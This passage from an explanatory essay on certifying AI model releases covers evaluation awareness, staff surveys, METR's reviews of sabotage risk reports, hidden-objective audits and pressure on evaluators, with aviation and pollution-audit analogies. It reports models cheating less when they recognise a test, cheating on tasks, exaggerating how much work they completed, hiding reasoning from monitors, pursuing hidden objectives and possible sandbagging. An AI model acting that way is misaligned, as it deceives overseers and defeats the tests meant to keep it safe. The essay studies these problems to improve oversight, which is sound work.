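A model may also behave well only because it has recognised a test, as OpenAI's Astra may have done. Anthropic published figures on this in its November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from a set of automated behaviour tests. A judge then rated from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested had influenced the model. A rating of 6 or more meant that this awareness was connected to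 a concrete choice.

Mythos 5.2 got such a rating in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

A model that suspects a test may behave as it otherwise would, or it may avoid something harmful that it would have done in real use, so these figures don't mean that 43 per cent of the good results were false. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of which way awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

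A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect more directly. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated the trial with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, the rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, compared with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

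peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It does suggest a worrying explanation for Fable 5.2's good record on a wider set of similar traps, where it almost never cheated in most environments. On an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, the model did cheat. At least some of its apparent honesty may therefore have come from recognising traps.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One advantage of having employees use a model for their daily work is that there is no test for it to recognise.

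### Asking the staff

When its automated tests could no longer rule out the research threshold, Anthropic asked its own employees.

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool | 16 technical staff, deliberately including people who were not heavy users |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Was it more than 50 per cent likely that, with three months of improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher? |
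| First answers | Nobody thought it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said the model could already do it |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |

The second result needs explaining, because five of the 16 had at first answered yes. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

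Clearing up inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic does not report going back to the 11 who said no, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Asking only the dissenters to reconsider can push them, even unintentionally, towards the answer their employer expects.

The follow-up may not have changed the decision. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided in advance to rule out the threshold if fewer than half the respondents thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below threefold. Opus 4.6 would have met that rule without the follow-up, with five of 16 saying yes and a median estimate of twofold. But "0 of 16" suggests a consensus that did not exist when staff first answered. Anthropic set no numerical rule for the second survey and admitted that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

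Staff have evidence that a test cannot easily provide, because they have given the model real work and seen the results. They reported, for instance, that Opus 4.6 lost track of context in large codebases and had poor taste in finding simple solutions. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, an engineer is well placed to judge whether the model did last week's task properly, because she soon finds out if she was wrong. She has had much less practice at predicting what the model could do after three more months of work on its tools.

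People may also misjudge the model's effect on their own work. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive. METR suspects this estimate was too high.

By September 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped using both the old tests and the headcounts. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had not run the earlier automated evaluations because recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of them. The threshold had also changed, and now concerned AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or that dramatically sped up AI progress.

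The most important evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's researchers was the company's own daily use of the model. It did not seem close to replacing them, and staff collected examples of where it fell short, such as stating guesses as facts and exaggerating how much of a task it had completed. Anthropic also used a new test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and asks it to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85 per cent, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a model that could fully replace its research staff.

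Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, perhaps because the model ran shorter investigations. This may well be correct, but defenders of fixed rules distrust this kind of explanation because staff were judging the new test by their impressions.

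Anthropic reached a similar conclusion later that month in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, citing outside testing, internal measures of the pace of development, and the gap between the model's abilities and those of the company's researchers.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 includes an assessment by METR (2026), which thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based its view of the model's progress mainly on one research task, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's decisions on such thresholds as "a function of vibes", made after staff have gathered a lot of data. He thinks most of these decisions are good but disputes the one on AI research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the speed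 of this work, and he points to a METR estimate that AI was already speeding it up at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as three.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic on a related point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Well-informed people can reach different conclusions when no test is hard enough to settle the question, though they do not all see the same evidence, since outside evaluators depend on what the company shares.

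### Turning misses into tests

Defenders of fixed tests have a good reply, which is that every miss can become a permanent test. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and within days it was adding one. A company keeps its tests even if a tester who is good at spotting flattery leaves, and rerunning them takes little effort. After enough incidents, the tests should contain most of what experienced people have learned.

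There is some evidence that automated tests help with problems people have already found. People who read the transcripts of Opus 4.5's tests found that it had broken the rules of a programming task, and three months later an automated analysis found Opus 4.6 doing the same. OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use.

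Suppose each new model has ten new kinds of serious fault, and people find all of them after release and write a test for each. Suppose also that each old fault has a 20 per cent chance of returning in any later model. After ten models the developer has 100 tests, which catch about 20 returning faults before the eleventh model is released. But none of the tests cover the eleventh model's ten new faults, so it is released with as many new faults as the first model was.

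Whether a test's real coverage keeps up with new models depends on the kind of test. Tests of what a model can do can become outdated very quickly. Anthropic released at least eight major models between November 2025 and the release described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In that time, the research tests that Opus 4.5 had only just passed became saturated, and Anthropic stopped using them. CoBench may last longer, since engineers keep solving new problems that could become new questions.

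Tests of how a model behaves should last longer. A question that exposed flattery in 2025 can still expose it in 2027, unless the model has learned to recognise it. But findings about behaviour can also go out of date abruptly. For example, peralice had written about models that kept cheating when it was obvious they were being tested, and four days later the finding no longer held with Fable 5.2.

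Faults can also change form. The experts who examined Mythos 5.1's knowledge of biology noticed that it had almost stopped making up references but occasionally misrepresented the conclusions of real papers instead. Software that checks whether each cited paper exists would record a clear improvement, but someone who knows the field is needed to notice that a paper doesn't support the claim.

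## Whether human certifiers bring out what a team has not disclosed

A company can turn a fault into a test only after someone has reported it. Staff often know or suspect things about a system that never reach the person deciding on its release. One argument for a human certifier is that she can ask staff directly, but how well this works depends on why the information did not reach her.

### Four reasons why a doubt goes missing

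Suppose a company is about to release a tool that summarises patients' notes for hospital doctors. The certifier receives a file with the test results, a completed checklist and a two-page summary. The file could leave out an important doubt for any of four reasons.

| Kind of undisclosed uncertainty | Example | Would a document check find it? | What else might find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown: nobody on the team is aware of it | The tool leaves out allergies when the notes are handwritten, and the team has tried only typed notes | Not the fault, but a careful reader may see that no test covers handwriting | Asking what the team has not tried, then testing it |
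| Unasked: someone knows, but no form asks | An engineer knows that nearly all the test notes came from one hospital | No | An open question to the engineer |
| Lost: someone wrote it down, but the summary omits it | A tester recorded wrong doses for 4 of 50 children, while the summary gives only the overall accuracy of 99 per cent | Yes, if the reader opens the tester's record | Asking the tester which results worried her |
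| Withheld: someone leaves it out on purpose | A manager reports the third run of a safety test and omits two failed runs | Sometimes, if software logs every run | Asking several people separately |

Document checks work best for lost uncertainty, because the information is already in writing and someone only has to compare the summary with the underlying records. They are no use for unasked uncertainty, which exists only in somebody's head. A box on the form for "other concerns" might help, but people can be reluctant to put a vague worry in writing under their own name.

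A direct question may bring out information a team has withheld, because some people who would leave a fact out of a report would not lie about it. A manager who has hidden two failed runs would, if asked about them, have to choose between admitting them and making a false statement to a named person, though he may be willing to lie. Questioning can't reveal what nobody knows, but it can prompt a team to go and look.

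### What a good certifier asks

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by researchers mostly at Google, proposes one of the best-known methods for this kind of investigation. A dedicated team of employees audits a product while their colleagues are still developing it. The method is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors compare the product with the company's own principles and produce documents at each stage, and their findings can inform a decision to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

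Employees were chosen as auditors because outsiders could usually see only a model's outputs, while employees could also examine its training data and earlier versions. The drawback is that these auditors work for the company they are auditing.

Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions on checklists, because people can answer them without thinking. They suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. If the certifier of the medical tool asks, "Did you test a representative sample of notes?", the engineer may honestly say yes. If she asks how the team chose the notes, he will probably mention that they came from one hospital.

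The certifier should collect known risks before looking for new ones. Raji and colleagues borrow this step from failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method. The auditors interview designers, engineers and managers about known problems, then work through how the product could fail. These interviews should include the people who ran the tests, since the author of a summary may not know that some runs crashed.

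Two reviews by METR, the non-profit evaluator, show what reviewers can learn by asking other questions. Both concern reports in which Anthropic argued that its Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model often made excuses for incomplete solutions in its written reasoning, such as calling a problem "directionally correct". A test that records only whether the model solved a task would miss this habit, so a certifier needs to read some of the raw output herself.

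A certifier should also ask what evidence is missing. A company may have found no incidents because its model is safe or because it did not look very hard. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) said Anthropic's claims to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into finding and recording incidents.

Certifiers can also usefully ask which results would make the team delay a release. If the team can't name any, its tests probably have little influence on the decision. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals.

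More recent proposals would require much deeper access than Raji and colleagues thought outsiders could get. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest, describes an auditing framework from AVERI, an institute founded in January 2026. AVERI argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. The digest also reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders review how a developer trained a model as well as the finished product. Reviewers would examine the changes staff made during training, what staff had seen beforehand, and how they responded.

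Apollo reasons that a series of sensible decisions can have a bad overall effect. Suppose staff notice troubling statements in a model's reasoning and train it on examples that look better. If they do this often enough, the model may learn to keep such statements out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour. Each decision might look fine in its own record, and nobody would have knowingly hidden anything, so a reviewer would have to ask about the whole history.

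Questioning depends heavily on the person doing it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people can distrust audits for this reason, and recommend following an established procedure. Certifiers could sensibly begin with a fixed set of questions that every team has to answer, then ask about whatever else they want to pursue.

### An audit with a known answer

It is hard to measure how much certifiers miss, because nobody knows everything there was to find. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by deliberately training a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about biases in the software that scores AI replies during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases, and it developed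 a general aim of doing whatever it believed would score well, even if users would not want it.

Four teams who did not know about the hidden objective then had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could study its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

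The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviour this broad, common and easy to trigger. It was concerned about subtler or rarer faults, and the experiment shows little about those.

An audit game also differs from a real release. The teams were assembled to look for something wrong, while a certifier usually sees products that are mostly fine and may become less attentive. The teams could find out at the end whether they were right. They also faced no launch date and had nothing to lose by reporting a problem.

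The most important difference for this question is that the teams investigated a model, not its developers. The people who knew the answer kept quiet because the rules required it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with enough access can find unknown faults, but it provides almost no evidence on whether questioning colleagues brings out what they know. A closer test would remove some important facts from the files of real releases and let half of the certifiers question the staff while the others worked only from the documents.

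### What METR asked the developers

The best evidence on questioning comes from METR's work with AI companies. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it could measure the model's behaviour, but the results would be misleading if OpenAI knew of something that undermined them. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident in its measurements and in the results of its monitoring.

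The public report on GPT-5 does not contain the whole checklist. Lucas Sato, replying for METR in an online discussion, wrote that METR had redacted some details and specific wording, and that this did not affect its conclusions. But METR published the similar list of ten assumptions it sent to Anthropic later that month, which included the following:

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Why it matters |
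|---|---|
| Training did not quietly reduce an ability relevant to the company's danger thresholds | A low score might otherwise hide an ability that someone could restore |
| Training did not penalise the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning | The model might have learned to leave such thoughts out |
| No earlier version had deliberately done badly on tests, and monitoring should have caught it if one had | The final version might do the same less obviously |
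| METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen | METR might otherwise underestimate the model |
| Anthropic had not kept back any other information essential to judging the limits of the model's dangerous abilities | Something important might not fit any of the other questions |

For each item, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. The last item in the table is almost an open question, because it makes the company responsible for thinking of anything METR forgot to ask.

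In one of its answers, Anthropic initially wrote that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This mattered because Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to detect bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information on the subject alongside another model.

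This is the clearest documented case of a questioner uncovering something that a developer's own report had missed. The cause seems to have been miscommunication inside the company, not concealment. The staff who completed the checklist did not know the answer, but it was available from other people or records at Anthropic. A reviewer who only checked that every item had an answer would have accepted "negligible". METR asked a second question because it knew how much depended on the first question.

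METR also tried to check the answers with people who had not written them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew of an error could notice it. It also requested private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff directly. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company's account. One interview is little protection against withheld information, particularly if people with something awkward to say are less likely to volunteer.

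The questioning improved the report. METR's list of problems shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft to 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published review, though some of the final ones were new. The questioning did not change the main conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR agreed that it was low.

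For the 2026 review, METR asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points, and some of the answers revealed problems that were not in the risk report. Anthropic had used AI to scan its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them. Staff had then done a basic check of the unscanned exercises and found nothing that looked worse than the rest. METR downgraded its objection after learning about this check and seeing more of the results.

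Anthropic also privately disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. The model was probably less capable of this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A corrected score alone would have reassured a certifier about the ability without giving them this reason to be cautious about the other experiments.

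These cases show that follow-up questions can bring out uncertainty that no one had asked about and correct mistaken answers. They provide much less evidence about whether questions can bring out information a team is withholding, because Anthropic had invited review and was cooperating. They also do not show how well a certifier would do before a launch, because METR completed both reviews after Anthropic had released the models. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

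### What outsiders may publish

An outside evaluator may learn something important that the public never hears about. METR tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its own non-public information could appear in the public report.

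METR states at the start of the public report that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers who can't see the missing material at least have the assurance of someone who has seen it. If METR had thought an omission important, it could have qualified the statement, and the company would have had to consider how that looked.

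The statement depends on METR's judgement of what was important, which METR admits was subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without affecting the statement. Any company could also withdraw from the project without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left.

METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

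The companies' control over publication has varied from one exercise to the next.

| METR's work | What the company could control |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's first risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and made no changes |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
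| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Companies could remove their own non-public information or withdraw, but could not veto the report |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |

OpenAI shared a lot of information for the June evaluation, including updated answers to the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire and accounts of internal incidents. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review only for confidential material, and says this review did not affect its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

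These terms are fairly typical of OpenAI's arrangements with outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing and define confidential information to include the testers' own results and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

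Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. An evaluator's report could reveal how to build a competing model or get round a safeguard, and a company that could not rely on confidentiality would probably share much less. Confidentiality agreements help an evaluator learn more, but they limit what other people learn from her. This limit matters less for a certifier inside the company, who can act on what she hears without publishing it, although outsiders then have little way of checking what she did.

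Confidentiality can also make it harder for evaluators to check each other's work. METR (2026) limits its most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a colleague who might spot a mistake may not be allowed to see the evidence.

Money could also influence evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay its testers and says payment never depends on the results. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it refuses payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models. Companies can also decide whether to invite an evaluator back, which is probably the larger problem.

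A legal requirement would reduce that dependence. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, as *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports. The audits will examine whether companies comply with their obligations. Developers will still choose and presumably pay their auditors, so they could favor lenient ones. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditors.

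### A safeguard that outsiders could not check

Even a cooperative company and a capable evaluator may fail to establish whether a product is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The model was very good at hacking, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop the public from misusing this ability. After six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request.

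OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that, in its own tests, the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

OpenAI disclosed both the problem and the repair. The repair may well have been good, and OpenAI also monitored users and could ban them, but the institute had tested a version that OpenAI later changed. A certifier should therefore ask whether the tested version is the one the company will release, and be able to delay the launch if it isn't. The institute could ask this but could not require another test, and nobody could have answered the question in an interview.

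### Keeping the test secret from the developer

In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a different remedy for the lack of trust between developers and evaluators. An evaluator normally has to send her test questions to the developer's computers, where the company could read them and train its next model on them. Running the model on her own computers would avoid this, but companies almost never hand over a model in a form that someone could copy.

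A double-blind evaluation lets a developer keep its model secret while the evaluator keeps its questions secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe how Google tested one of its small Gemini models this way. The model and the questions were encrypted and put into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator should be unable to read. Both sides first had to approve the software that would run there. AVERI used unpublished questions from a safety test by MLCommons, an industry group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

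OpenMined took nearly a decade to develop the software. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites an estimate that the encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing needed. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. The protection was incomplete because the partners could not inspect all of the code and relied partly on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was genuine.

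Double-blind evaluation can help find unknown faults, since a developer can't prepare a model for questions it has never seen. It doesn't bring out what staff know but have not mentioned, and an evaluator who works only through an enclave might have less contact with staff. It also doesn't guarantee public disclosure. AVERI reported its findings to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score.

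The technique might eventually help with the GPT-5.5 problem, because an enclave can provide evidence of which software ran during a test. Someone would still need to confirm that the public was getting the same software. Some safeguards, such as staff who investigate suspicious accounts, can't be put in an enclave.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Another remedy is to bring the evaluators into the company, though the main difficulty is that the agreed scope can exclude important questions. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board through which the company's AI agents had communicated, which they probably could not have done from a summary. But the agreed scope excluded one of the most important questions, how the behaviour had arisen during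 training. OpenAI's own account, published the same day as theirs, reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

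Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including whether training encourages this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

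Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that credible organisations were doing useful work that OpenAI had voluntarily allowed, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

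Full access makes it easier to find uncertainty that a team has not disclosed. An evaluator who has to agree in advance what she will look at can investigate only the risks she already suspects. An employee with full access can overhear a complaint at lunch, search the company's messages for it and ask its author what happened. Much of the uncertainty that nobody asked about probably comes to light this way, and nobody could have put it in a scope agreement because nobody outside the team knew it existed.

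Two features of the pilot could partly make up for this. OpenAI's published protocols include discussions with employees, which may produce more than the single interview METR managed at Anthropic in 2025. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers are more likely to find out if OpenAI refuses to let Apollo see something important.

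## How pressure to ship affects tests and certifiers

Even a certifier with full access may approve a product too readily if her company has already given customers a release date. Deadlines also affect tests, because people decide how long testing lasts and how to respond to a bad score. Whether to rely more on tests or on people therefore depends partly on which is less affected by deadline pressure just before a launch.

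### What a deadline can do

Suppose a company has promised schools a tutoring app for the first day of term. In the weeks before, pressure to keep that promise can distort the release decision in at least five ways, even if everyone involved is honest.

The company may cut testing time. If a serious fault turns up about once in every 20 days of testing, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it in 60 days but only a 22 per cent chance in 5. If they miss it, the report from the short test will look as clean as one from a long test of an app with no serious faults.

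Managers may shift the burden of proof, and whoever bears it usually loses when there is little evidence either way. In June, the team had to show that the app was safe for ten-year-olds, but by late August a worried engineer may have to show that it is dangerous.

Under pressure to ship, someone may loosen a threshold that the system has failed to meet. For example, the company had agreed that the app could get at most 2 per cent of mathematics answers wrong, but it gets 2.6 per cent wrong. A manager points out that many human tutors do worse and suggests raising the limit to 3 per cent.

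The company may also choose or pay the person who judges its app. An outside assessor who fails the app in August may not get next year's contract. That can influence her even if nobody threatens her and she believes the money makes no difference.

People may soften doubts as they report them to their superiors. Suppose a tester writes that an app gives dangerous advice to pupils who mention self-harm. Her manager reports "open questions on sensitive topics", and the director writes "sensitive topics: monitoring in place" on a slide. The chief executive then approves a launch that the tester would have stopped.

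### Challenger

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On the coldest launch so far, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past them. The evening before the launch, Thiokol advised NASA not to fly below that temperature.

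NASA's managers challenged this advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then withdrew the company's objection.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of normal practice. The engineers couldn't prove it because they had few cold launches to study, and gas had also leaked on a warm day. If NASA had instead asked Thiokol to show that the seals would work in the cold, the same limited data would have stopped the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

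The commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, described other failures in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). In 1985, NASA had formally made the O-ring problem a reason not to launch, but Mulloy had waived this constraint before every flight since. The senior officials who gave final approval did not know about the waivers or about Thiokol's original advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

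The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less dramatic explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that over several years both engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal. If she is right, a braver certifier on the evening before the launch would have helped, but the problem had started years earlier. An AI company could come to accept a small known fault in the same way if it releases successive models with that fault and treats each release without an incident as proof that the fault is harmless.

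### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing chose, paid and managed its "authorised representatives", but they owed their certification duties to the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, Boeing's MCAS software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The majority staff of the House transport committee investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

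Boeing was under strong commercial pressure when it developed the 737 MAX. It was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a discount of at least $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a reason to avoid drawing the FAA's attention to anything that might require such training. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as part of an existing system because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training.

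Important facts reached the FAA late or not at all. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this test but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also waited more than a year before telling the FAA that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes.

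The committee's staff obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when the company was still certifying the MAX. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular omission, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a certification system has a serious problem if more than a quarter of its certifiers worry about reporting pressure.

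In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people at manufacturers who do certification work on the agency's behalf, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. Congress kept this delegation, partly because the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to do the work itself. AI developers in the United States mostly judge their own models without even the formal duty to a regulator that Boeing's representatives had.

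### An experiment with pollution auditors

Accidents are a poor guide to how much pressure usually matters, because investigators study the cases that ended badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this effect directly in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to commission a pollution audit every year. In a two-year experiment, the economists worked with the state regulator to place 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and leave another 240 under the old ones.

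| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Did anyone recheck the readings? | Rarely | Independent engineers measured a random sample again |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from their chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ), with most of the reduction coming from the worst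 polluters.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Appointing people of good character would not have been enough, because the same people, with the same skills and equipment, gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone would check their work.

This is the strongest causal evidence on pressure, and part of it should apply to AI. A developer that chooses its outside evaluators and decides whether to invite them back is in much the same position as a plant under the old rules. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will have the same weakness.

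Other parts apply less well to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again within days and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument can show whether a certifier was right to judge a model's remaining risks acceptable. Rechecking would work best for things like test scores and the number of failed runs. Random assignment needs a large supply of auditors, but very few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. The plants cleaned up because a regulator might act on an honest report, so honest reports on AI would have less effect where nobody outside the company can stop a release.

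The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A company that only started paying its evaluators from a central fund should not expect an 80 per cent improvement.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

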